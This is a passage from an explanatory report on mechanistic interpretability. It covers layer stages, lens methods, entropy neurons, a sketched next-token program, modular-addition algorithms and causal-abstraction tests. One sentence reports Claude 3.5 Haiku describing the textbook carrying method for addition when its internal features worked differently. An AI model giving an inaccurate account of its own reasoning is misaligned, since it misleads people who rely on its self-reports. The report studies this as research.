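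Weiss and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they didn't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, and that such models are "not realizable in any programming language". They gave no argument for this. Huang and colleagues consider it unlikely that a whole language model is a simple RASP program, because its training text is varied and includes grammar and knowledge of the world. But they think it might contain simple subprograms for particular tasks. Induction heads in language models support this idea, since they do the same thing as the copying program.

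Sun and Toneva looked for such a connection in GPT-2 without writing a program. They compared its activations when it predicts the next token with those when it names parts of speech, such as *noun* for *tree*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity was 0.48 for all tokens together. It was significantly higher for sentence-ending punctuation and for closing brackets and quotation marks, but not for articles or prepositions. If GPT-2 has readable subprograms for syntax, its prediction of closing marks may be a good place to look for them.

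## What program sketch can be written today, and which lines are blank?

Researchers can arrange the mechanisms found so far into a rough program, although nobody can decompile a language model that writes English. They first have to work out the order of the steps. A transformer always runs its layers in the same order, so researchers can learn what happens early and late by disturbing single layers or by reading the residual stream between them.

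### Skipping and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran eight GPT-2 and Pythia models with either one layer removed or two neighbouring layers swapped, repeating this for every layer. Without retraining, the altered models generally kept 72% to 95% of the intact models' top predictions. The exception was removing the first layer, which made every model spread its probability thinly over many tokens, apparently because the later layers no longer received the current token in a form they could use. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models.

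Swapping two middle layers did less harm than removing one. Swapping two lines would break most programs if the second line needed the result of the first, so the middle layers don't seem to form a strict chain of steps. Lad and colleagues suggest that many short routes through the model contribute to the same prediction, because every layer adds to a shared stream. But at the low end of the range, removing a single layer still changed more than a quarter of the top predictions.

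*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) seems to report the opposite for Qwen and Llama models: disturbing a band of middle layers affects later computation more than disturbing the outer layers does. But the two results are measurements of different things, because a later layer can change what it computes without changing which token ranks highest.

### Four stages, or three

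Lad and colleagues combined these experiments with other measurements on 16 models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights, and proposed that language models work in four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Merge pieces into words and names | Early attention heads look mostly at nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Work out what words mean in context | Probes for word meaning do best in the middle layers |
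| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into likely next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the middle |
| Residual sharpening | Remove what no longer helps | Neurons that suppress particular tokens dominate the last layers |

They call this a hypothesis. The boundaries are approximate, several stages can share a layer, and individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

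The first stage has the most direct support. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) recounts that earlier researchers found neurons that respond to *Libertarian* in a model whose tokenizer splits the word into *Libert* and *arian*. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced the merging of English word pieces in Llama 2 to a two-step process in one early layer. They found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families, spread over one to ten layers depending on how the model encodes token positions.

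For the second stage, Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word like *bank* has the same meaning in two sentences. The probes were most accurate around the middle of the model, but at that point the model's prediction of the next token was still vague.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested the second half of a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, on ten maths problems. They skipped a layer for early tokens and measured how much this changed the model's computation on later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top, but the same layers were important for the token being predicted at the time. The second half therefore seems to refine the current prediction and leave little for later tokens to use. Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that the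 model uses more layers for questions with more steps. This fits poorly with the trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku getting from Dallas to Austin through Texas, in which the model uses one result to reach the next.

Other researchers divide the layers differently. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) proposes stages of conceptualization, reasoning and textualization. For example, the model encodes the question *What is the capital of France?*, then derives the answer and puts it into words. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also describes three stages, starting with mixing information between tokens and ending with refining the prediction. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) finds boundaries at layers 6 and 25 of Qwen3-8B. Running layers 18 to 22 twice makes that model more accurate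 on exam questions. Lad and colleagues had also seen better benchmark results from repeating layers, but near the end of the model, and they attributed the improvement to sharper predictions. The outlines roughly agree about the first and last layers but disagree about the middle, and the label "reasoning" doesn't explain what happens there.

### Reading a prediction before it is finished

The first section of this report applied the toy model's output rows after each step, to see how the probability of *sat* grew. This technique is the logit lens. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the table of output rows, the scores are

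$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

where Norm is the rescaling that real models apply before the output. The lens acts as if all the remaining layers added nothing.

The logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2. But Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that, in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction was often just the last token the model had read. One reason is that different layers can store the same information in different ways. If an early layer in the toy stored its two numbers in the opposite order, the output rows would treat each number as the other.

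Belrose and colleagues therefore train a translator for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a list of constants $b_\ell$:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

In the toy example, $A_\ell$ would swap the two numbers back. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ so that the lens's prediction matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This tuned lens predicts much better than the logit lens, and the directions in the stream that influence its predictions tend to influence the model's output also.

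In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues used tuned lenses on four models. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time after the first layer, compared with about a third of the time after the last layer. Later layers replaced 60% to 80% of the early predictions. When the final prediction was a word like *the*, it first became the top prediction around layer 5 of 32 on average, compared with about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

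The early guesses might come from the lens instead of the model, since the best prediction from little information is usually a common word. Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with a thousandth of the usual updates for the most common token, and that token still dominated the guesses at early layers. This makes it less likely that the guesses are a quirk of the lens's training, but it doesn't show that later layers use them.

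In another experiment, which doesn't depend on the lens, they gave Pythia-6.9B a multiple-choice question with the options A to D, and replaced its activations at one layer with those from a question about whether a text was positive or negative. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a later one. So the model first determines which answers are possible and then chooses between them, at least when the prompt lists the options.

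### Neurons that adjust confidence

Some neurons in the last layer have large output weights but hardly change any token's score directly. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains that these "entropy neurons" write to the stream in directions nearly perpendicular to the output rows, which makes the stream longer. The final rescaling divides the stream by that greater length, so all the scores shrink.

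Suppose the stream is (3, 4, 0). The output rows multiply the first number by ten to score *cat* and the second by ten to score *dog*, and no row uses the third. The stream is first divided by its length, 5, so the scores are 6 and 8, and *dog* gets a probability of 88%. If an entropy neuron adds 12 to the third number, the length becomes 13 and the scores drop to 2.3 and 3.1. *Dog* is still the top prediction, but its probability falls to 68%.

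Spreading out the predictions raises the loss a little when the model is right and lowers it a lot when the model is wrong. In one text, GPT-2 wrongly gave a high probability to *otherapy* after *Mes*, and an entropy neuron limited the loss. The same neuron becomes active when a passage repeats. Holding its activation at its average from before the repeat made GPT-2's predictions up to 70% less spread out, as measured by entropy. Disabling induction heads made the neuron much less active. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that push the predictions towards or away from the general frequencies of words.

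### The sketch

The program below is this report's own assembly. It joins mechanisms that different researchers found in different models, and nobody has shown that any one model works this way. Each step has one of three marks:

- FOUND: researchers have found parts that do this job in at least one model trained on ordinary text.
- POSSIBLE: transformers have learned to do this on artificial data, but it isn't clear that language models do.
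- BLANK: nobody knows how to write this function for ordinary text.

```python
def next_token_probabilities(tokens):
    # Start with a crude guess, and merge tokens into words.
    scores = frequency_scores()                          # FOUND
    words = merge_pieces(tokens)                         # FOUND

    # Gather context.
    phrases = group_into_phrases(words)                  # POSSIBLE
    number = singular_or_plural(subject(phrases))        # FOUND
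    scene = update_scene(words, phrases)                 # BLANK
    direction = choose_direction(scene)                  # BLANK

    # Look up associations.
    features = choose_relevant_features(words, scene,

direction)       # BLANK
    facts = look_up(fact_table, features)                # FOUND

    # Copy from the context.
    repeats = induction_scores(tokens)                   # FOUND
    parallels = similar_place_scores(words)              # BLANK

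    # Propose candidates.
    scores += phrase_scores(tokens[-4:])                 # FOUND
    scores += verb_scores(number)                        # FOUND

    # Weigh them against the other evidence.
    scores += combine_the_evidence(facts, repeats,
                                   parallels)            # BLANK

    # Sharpen the distribution.
    scores -= suppression_scores(words)                  # FOUND
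    doubt = chance_of_error(scores, repeats)             # BLANK
    scores /= 1 + doubt                                  # FOUND
    return softmax(scores)                               # FOUND
```

Ten steps are marked FOUND, but some of them still leave a lot unexplained. Nobody can read the fact table out of a model's weights, so a programmer would have to take it from an encyclopedia. Lad and colleagues identify suppression neurons by the tokens whose scores they lower, but this doesn't explain what activates each neuron. The step that determines whether the subject is singular or plural depends on `group_into_phrases`, for which the best evidence comes from artificial grammars.

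The sketch is also tidier than a transformer. A real model has no separate list of scores until its last step, and it does all this work in one shared stream at every token position. The swapping experiments suggest a model's middle steps depend on each other less than the sketch's do.

### *They rang a …*

In the paragraph about Nora and Tim, the siblings stand within sight of the Eiffel Tower while the keys to their flat are at home. Suppose the text so far ends with *and rang a*. The next word should be *locksmith*, and this is what happens when a person works through the program:

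1. `frequency_scores` favours *the*, *of* and other common words.
2. `merge_pieces` joins the pieces of *Eiffel*, if the tokenizer has split it.
3. `group_into_phrases` finds that *they* is the subject of *rang*. The next word isn't a verb, so `verb_scores` will have nothing to add.
4. `update_scene` should record that Nora and Tim are locked out. The text never says so, and the program stalls.

The program can continue only if the blank functions return nothing. The fact table then contributes nothing either, because nothing specifies what to look up. `induction_scores` searches for an earlier *a*, but this is the first one in the paragraph. Only `phrase_scores` contributes, because it includes the common phrase *rang a bell*.

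The next table uses made-up scores of 3 for *bell*, 2 for *friend* and 0.5 for *locksmith*, and ignores all other words:

| | *bell* | *friend* | *locksmith* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank functions return nothing | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| Evidence adds 4 to *locksmith* | 17% | 6% | 77% |
| The same, with a doubt of 1 | 27% | 16% | 57% |

The program most likely writes *rang a bell*, which is grammatical but leaves the siblings on the street. The second row shows what a working `combine_the_evidence` could do, but a person who already knew the answer supplied the 4.

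The sketch does better earlier in the sentence. Once it has *the Eiffel*, the phrase table easily supplies *Tower*. The later parts of a name also seem to be easier for real models. When Pythia-6.9B recalled facts three tokens long, Gupta and colleagues saw the first token emerge around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. To produce *Eiffel*, the program has to pick *Paris* from everything mentioned so far. It could look up every word instead, but then *train* would suggest *station*, which also fits after *within sight of the*.

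### Functions whose names hide the difficulty

The names of the blank functions are like the filler words that Craver warned about, because they make a gap look like a step.

The function `choose_relevant_features` is still blank. Lad and colleagues point out that the middle layers contain meaningful features before the model has a confident prediction, and that something has to keep the relevant ones and filter out the rest. But "relevant" means relevant to the next word, which the program hasn't computed yet. Researchers can explain the choice in single cases. In the question about Dallas, for example, the word *capital* makes the model retrieve a city. To fill in the function, they would need a general account of how the words in a text determine which features the attention heads fetch. A good test of that account would be to predict which features will reach the last token of a new text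 before running the model on it.

`similar_place_scores` still lacks the test for similar meaning or function that the more abstract induction heads use. Bushnaq and colleagues' account of the head that links *is* to *it* and *there* has the right form because it lists which query pieces match which key pieces, but it covers only a small part of what one head does in a small model.

To fill in `update_scene`, researchers would have to know how a model stores the conclusion that Nora and Tim are locked out, and what happens to it when the locksmith opens the door. The model might store it in the workspace that Gurnee and colleagues describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on that paper by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), locates the workspace in a band of intermediate layers, where the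 sketch also needs it. The rules for using the workspace are still missing. The next step, `choose_direction`, has the same problem. Researchers have seen some models choose a rhyme in advance, but they would need similar evidence for the course of a story or an argument.

`combine_the_evidence` doesn't yet specify how much each source should count. If a story says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the fact table and the text disagree. Bau Lab's *Transformer Stages* describes research on such conflicts, in which different parts of the model compete and the context influences which part wins. Fixed weights, which a programmer could choose by trial on some text, probably aren't enough. Michaelov and colleagues' formula with four constants fitted language models less well as the models improved, although it included only word counts and similarity. If the weights have to change with every context,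 someone has to explain what sets them, which could be as hard as explaining the rest of the model.

The blank in `chance_of_error` is smaller. A model can lower its confidence through entropy neurons, and repeated text is one signal that activates them. Researchers would need to find the others and check whether a short list covers most of them.

### Measured against the requirements

A gears-level explanation has to be about a specific model, but this sketch combines findings from several. Its account of verb agreement comes from Pythia-1b, its account of uncertainty from GPT-2, and its account of fact lookup partly from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Someone could look for every step in one model, such as the smallest GPT-2, but some steps might not be there.

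The sketch marks its blanks, but it can't run as written. A programmer could complete it by making all six blank functions return nothing, then measure its loss on new text. The result would probably be a counting program with better verb choices and an unused fact table. It also wouldn't copy, because it finds the repeated words but has no way to weigh them.

The program's code fits on a page, but its phrase table, if built from enough text, could take up more space than the weights of the model the program is supposed to explain.

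Parts of the sketch pass Valentine's third test. If someone erased `induction_scores`, a reader could see that nothing else in the program can repeat an invented surname such as *Velk*, and could work out roughly what the missing function must do. But `choose_direction` fails the test, because the program would look complete without it.

No one has tested the sketch's intermediate values as a whole. Researchers have changed the grammatical number inside one model and the confidence inside another, and both changes had the effects that the sketch would predict. Most of the connections between the steps, such as how a scene determines which facts to look up, have not been tested.

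## How can we tell whether an explanation is the one the model uses?

A program that fills in every blank in the sketch could give the same next-token probabilities as GPT-2 on a large body of text and still work differently, because different programs can give the same answers. Researchers have studied this problem in detail in small networks that add numbers the way people do on a clock.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

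In modular addition, numbers that go past the end of the scale start again from the beginning, just as a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained one-layer transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12, and concluded that such networks learn at least two different algorithms.

Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The clock algorithm adds the angles. The result is 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1. The network stores the coordinates of the points instead of their angles, so it has to multiply coordinates, using identities such as

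$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

The pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this point is at 15°, and doubling the angle gives 30°, which is 1 again. The network only needs absolute values, which an MLP layer can easily compute, instead of products of the inputs.

The halfway point is closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart, which makes its direction harder to read. If $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for a possible answer $c$ are

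$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

| Sum | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1 | 0 |

With one circle, the pizza algorithm can't add 10 and 4, because the point halfway between them is the centre of the circle, as it is for 9 and 3. The trained networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

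Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention is the same for every token. In the fixed-attention transformer, the score of the right answer depended on how far apart the two numbers being added were, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The standard transformer didn't show this pattern. When they kept only one circle in the fixed-attention transformer, it got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at certain distances. The pizza formula then explained 99% of the variation in its scores. The clock formula explained 75%, which might have seemed good enough if no one had thought of the pizza algorithm.

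### One algorithm or two?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that clock and pizza are two different algorithms. They trained hundreds of networks and studied, as a group, all the neurons that work on the same circle. In both kinds of transformer, the inputs to these neurons formed the flat disc that the pizza algorithm would produce, even in a supposed clock network downloaded from Zhong and colleagues. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training.

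McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already argued that both algorithms are versions of one strategy. You can identify a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the first limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. This doesn't work exactly when the modulus is 59, because 59 is prime, but each circle still roughly narrows down the candidates, and several circles together leave one.

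*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard network as using the clock algorithm, so researchers haven't all accepted the new account. Part of the disagreement is about the level of description. Two networks can both use several circles to narrow down the candidates but combine the points on each circle differently. Whether they use the same algorithm depends on how much detail counts, so anyone who claims to have found "the" algorithm should state the level of detail they mean. But whether a standard network multiplies coordinates is a factual question that experiments can answer.

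### Removing parts and swapping values

Keeping only one circle is a form of ablation, and it was informative because the two algorithms would produce different errors. An ablation that only makes the output worse doesn't show what the ablated part does, even if it is adversarial like Bushnaq and colleagues'.

A more specific test is to swap an internal value between two inputs. Take a task with four letters, where the answer is *yes* if the letters match within both the first pair and the last pair, or within neither. For AABC, the answer is *no*, because only the first pair matches. One program could store whether the first pair matches, then compare that with whether the last pair matches. Another could store just the first letter and do all the comparing at the end. Both programs give the same answer for every input.

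Suppose we run both programs on DDEE and copy each one's stored value into its run on AABC. The first program replaces "match" with "match", so its answer is still *no*. The second replaces A with D, so the first pair no longer matches. Now neither pair matches, and the answer changes to *yes*. Researchers can make the same swap in a network and see which program predicts the result. The share of swaps that a program predicts correctly is its interchange intervention accuracy.

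Causal abstraction is the general theory behind this test. It requires a translation $\tau$ from the network's activations to the program's variables, such that

$$\tau(N(h)) = A(\tau(h))$$

Here $h$ is the network's activations at one stage, $N$ is its computation up to the next stage, and $A$ is the program's corresponding step. Running the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then running the program, even after researchers have changed the values.

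Networks usually spread a variable over many activations, so researchers apply a reversible transformation, such as a rotation, that collects it in one place. They then swap the values there and reverse the transformation. An optimizer finds the transformation that gives the best match with the program.

### When the translation does the work

The optimizer can find a match even when the network doesn't use the program. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that an arbitrarily complicated transformation can perfectly match any program to any network that does the task, under fairly mild assumptions. These are mainly that each layer's activations still contain all the information in the input, and that for any given output, some setting of those activations produces it. A sufficiently complicated transformation can then compute the program's answer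 after a swap and set the activations so that the network gives the same answer.

They also tested this on sentences like the one about Mary and John, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. Their program checks whether the person giving something is the first or the second one named. With a complicated enough transformation, the program's accuracy reached 100% even on untrained models with random weights. It also matched the 410-million-weight model almost perfectly at every stage of training, although that model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. So the match doesn't show that the model uses the program.

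Linear transformations, such as rotations, were much less permissive. Their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own ability during training. This suggests they reveal something about the model, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that formally. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody has yet found a variable in a pretrained language model that affects the model's output but requires a non-linear transformation to read. This supports allowing only linear transformations, but only weakly, because researchers have mostly used linear methods to look for variables.

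Another weakness of the complicated transformations was their low accuracy when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that hadn't occurred in the sentences used to fit them. So testing on new inputs can reveal a false match even when swaps alone can't.

### Stand-ins that fail on new inputs

New inputs can also reveal that a simplification leaves out something important. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings of brackets nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the queries and keys of the second layer's attention head and checked whether the simplified model made the same predictions as the original.

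Reducing the queries and keys to four dimensions barely changed the model's predictions for familiar patterns of brackets. For new patterns, which the original model handled almost perfectly, the simplified model often gave different answers. Its reduced queries and keys seemed to preserve coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but not the finer detail needed for harder strings.

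Another simplification made the head attend only to the token with the highest attention score. This stand-in matched the original well on new patterns, but it did slightly better than the original on strings nested more than ten deep. Someone who studied it would have overestimated the original model's abilities, rather than underestimating them as they would have with the four-dimensional stand-in.

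The problem also occurred in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original on characters the original had predicted correctly. When they simplified a head that behaved like an induction head, agreement on words that had appeared earlier in the code fell to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on programming languages the model hadn't seen. Agreement on spaces and common keywords varied less between languages. An average over all characters would therefore have hidden most of the damage to the model's ability to copy earlier words.

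We should require an explanation of a language model to predict how the model behaves on unusual text. For example, Gao and colleagues' account of how their model counts open brackets correctly predicted that the model would make errors on long lists.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

An explanation that passes several tests may still not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to list possible explanations. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A program could compute this as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". There are 56 such formulas of limited depth, before counting the different places in the network where each step could happen.

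They tried both of the usual approaches on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each:

- Starting from circuits, they removed everything outside each possible circuit and ran what was left. There were 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each could be interpreted as about 536 different arrangements of logical steps, for a total of 45,543 explanations.
- Starting from programs, they tested two candidates by swapping values. Both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different places.

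No network had exactly one explanation. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000.

These counts overstate the problem for language models. Méloux and colleagues count the same program in two different places as two explanations, which matters to someone who wants to edit the network but much less to someone who wants to know how it works. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases on which an explanation could fail. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, and a language model learns far more than four. But Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

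*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares the smallest GPT-2 with five models of the same architecture on choosing between two names. The five differ from one another only in their random starting point. All six models are at least 98.9% accurate. By the researchers' standard, exactly one pair of attention heads is enough to carry the relevant information in each of the five, while GPT-2 requires three heads. So a strict limit on size can sometimes single out one circuit within a model, but that circuit may be a different size in another model.

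### Recognising the same algorithm without stating it

If two models share an algorithm, an explanation of one should help explain the other. Sun and Toneva developed a way to check whether two models share an algorithm without first working out what it is. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task. They then compare a model's activations with those of its own variant and those of the other model. If its own variant is always closer, the score is 0. If its own variant is closer only half the time, as it would be by chance, the score is 1, and the two models count as having the same algorithm.

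Six of the programs check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Models that used different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, while comparing sorting with counting gave 0.01. The method can therefore also detect partial similarity, which would be useful in cases like the clock and the pizza.

On the task of choosing between two names, pairs of models from the same family scored 0.73 or 0.92 on average, depending on the family, while pairs of GPT-2 and Pythia models scored only 0.13. An explanation of how a small Pythia model does this task may therefore apply to a much larger Pythia model, but probably not to GPT-2. Sun and Toneva used circuits that other researchers had already found to make the variants, so the method still requires that work.

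### Stricter tests, simpler explanations, or several at once

One response is to require more of an explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that under the full theory of causal abstraction, an explanation must account for all of a network's states and justify leaving out any component. The usual swapping tests don't require this. They also recommend combining different kinds of tests. But *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that researchers have no accepted measures of how faithful or complete an explanation is, so they would first have to agree on what to require.

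Preferring the simplest explanation helps rule out Sutter and colleagues' complicated transformations, because the transformation counts as part of the explanation. It helps less when choosing between explanations of similar length. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why one extra node should be enough to rule out a completely different account. An algorithm that seems simple to a person can also be awkward for a network. Most people would think of the clock algorithm first, but the pizza algorithm is easier for a network that can't use attention to multiply.

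The last option is to accept several explanations if each supports correct predictions. Physicists do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the same motion in different terms. This seems reasonable for explanations that make the same predictions about new inputs and about the effects of changing the model. If their predictions differ, they are competing hypotheses, and researchers should run an experiment to distinguish them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness requires more, because it assumes that the model contains one true explanation to match.

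### If the question is only how talking is possible

Much of this matters less to someone who wants to know how any program could talk. The clock and pizza algorithms both show how a network can add, whichever one a particular network uses. Likewise, a second program that talked would be welcome even if it worked differently from the first. It would then not be a defect that the sketch combines parts from different models. But any such program would still have to write well about subjects its author hadn't tested it on, since a stand-in can do well on familiar text and fail elsewhere.

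Bushnaq also wanted to know the key gears of real language models, and for that it matters which algorithm a model uses. Someone who wrongly believed that a network with a single circle used the clock algorithm would know a correct way to add, but would not know why the network fails on 10 + 4.

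## Could the true explanation be too complex to be illuminating?

Bushnaq assumed that language models have key gears and that nobody had found them yet. One participant in his thread doubted that what he wanted exists. They guessed that something close to his Python sketch could be written but would be disappointing and mostly unilluminating. They thought an illuminating explanation might also exist but would be tremendously complex.

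The comment gives no reasons for this view, but some come from research on how much models store, how they add numbers and how often they use each skill.

### Fifty novels' worth of facts

The simplest case for the sceptic rests on storage:

1. A model can store a few bits of information per weight, including many facts that nobody could work out from other facts.
2. A complete explanation of the model has to include all of this information.
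3. The total is far more than a person can take in, so a complete explanation can't be illuminating.

In a later part of their *Physics of Language Models* series (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on made-up biographies, with details such as a birthday, a university and an employer, and calculated how much of this information the models had stored. The models stored up to about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about half as much when it appeared 100 times. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that models stored about 3.6 bits per weight.

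The model that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart has 67 million weights. At 2 bits each it could hold about 17 megabytes, and at 3.6 bits

$$\frac{67{,}000{,}000 \times 3.6}{8} \approx 30{,}000{,}000 \text{ bytes,}$$

or 30 megabytes. That is as much plain text as about fifty novels. A model with 100 billion weights could hold 45 gigabytes.

The third premise is the weak one, because length alone doesn't make something hard to understand. Anyone who has read one page of a telephone directory understands how the rest of it works. Similarly, if the 30 megabytes were mostly entries like `landmark["Paris"] = "Eiffel Tower"`, you could understand how the program uses all of them by reading a few lines of code.

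But we can't tell from the capacity figures how much of a model consists of such entries. Suppose 99% of the 30 megabytes were facts and 1% were rules for using them. The rules would take up 300 kilobytes, or about 7,500 lines of code of 40 characters each, which a programmer could read in a few weeks. If the rules took up 10%, they would run to 75,000 lines. The experiments with biographies and random strings can't give us the real proportion, because the researchers chose data that contained almost nothing but arbitrary facts. When Morris and colleagues trained models on more ordinary text than they could store, the models memorised less of each text and relied more on patterns that many texts share.

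The weights also aren't sorted into facts and rules, and Nanda and colleagues couldn't read even a table of athletes and their sports from the MLP layers.

### Addition without the addition algorithm

A large collection of rules would be a more serious problem than a large collection of facts. Addition is a good test of whether models learn such a collection of rules, because a short exact method exists and the training text must describe it many times.

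Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that several language models don't use such a method. Instead, many neurons each respond to a narrow pattern in the numbers, such as a result within a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that fit. No single neuron determines the answer. For 36 + 59, one rule might raise the score of every number from 90 to 99, and another the score of every number that ends in 5. Only one of these rules would raise the score of 92 or 85, but both would raise the score of 95.

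The Anthropic researchers who traced the route from Dallas to Austin found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates the sum, while another uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ends in 5. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, because only one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the textbook method of carrying the 1.

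If training produces a collection of narrow rules even for addition, it seems unlikely to produce a short algorithm for conversation, and nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists. Someone in Bushnaq's thread strongly suspected that every transformer is just a vast pile of heuristics. According to another comment, a program decompiled from a TinyStories model would probably be tens to hundreds of megabytes of spaghetti code. The commenter compares this to the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. A person could follow the decompiled code by hand and write English stories without learning how the program writes them.

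The estimate of hundreds of megabytes may be too high. At 3.6 bits per weight, the one-layer TinyStories model with 21 million weights can store only about 9 megabytes. A 100-megabyte listing would therefore probably be very repetitive, and a better description could be shorter.

Some trained networks learn compact algorithms, such as the models that Huang and colleagues decompiled into a few lines of code. The person who suspected a pile of heuristics made an exception for tasks that have a simple algorithm and enough training data. These cases offer only limited reassurance about language models, because each of those networks trained on a single task and a language model trains on many at once.

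A better reply is that many rules can follow from a few principles. In Claude's method of addition, a full table of last digits has 100 entries, one for each pair of digits. Someone who lost the entry for 6 and 9 could restore it by adding them, so the table passes Valentine's third test. The method can also be described in two sentences, however many features the model needs to carry it out. A list of neurons that respond to ranges is less satisfying, because the other ranges don't explain why one runs from 90 to 99 instead of 88 to 97.

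### When the description creates the mess

A model can also look like a heap of rules because researchers have described it in the wrong terms. Bushnaq imagines a model that represents a thousand animals using fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Each animal has its own direction in the model's activations, which is a mixture of the fifty attributes.

Some of the model's circuits look up facts about a particular animal. Others use an attribute, for instance to work out that a furry animal in the room could cause trouble for people with allergies. Researchers have to choose which features to draw in their diagram:

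| Circuit | Connections if the features are animals | Connections if the features are attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up a fact about cats | 1 | 50 |
| Responds to size | 1,000 | 1 |

Choosing either set makes half of the circuits look simple and the other half look messy. Including both sets doesn't help, because each set already accounts for all of the activations. A diagram with both would have to split every activation between them, so every circuit would connect to both sets and look messy.

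One critic objected that the attributes are the real units and the animals are only common combinations of them. Bushnaq replied that the model has circuits that respond specifically to those combinations, and that these circuits would be very hard to recognise in a diagram of attributes. He proposes looking for simple circuits in the weights first, then inferring the features from what the circuits read and write.

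The example is invented, so it can't show how much of the apparent complexity of real models comes from poor descriptions. But it does show that a complicated diagram is weak evidence of a complicated model. In a real case of this, Huang and colleagues reduced the 16 million lines to three.

### A million skills

Better descriptions would help less if a model had a huge number of skills with little in common. Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's abilities consist of discrete skills, some of them useful far more often than others. In their account, larger models learn more of the rare skills, which would explain why the loss falls smoothly as models grow, even if each skill appears suddenly. To look for such skills in a small Pythia model, they grouped tokens that would change its weights in similar ways during training. One group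 contained continuations of numbered sequences, and another contained line breaks in text of limited width.

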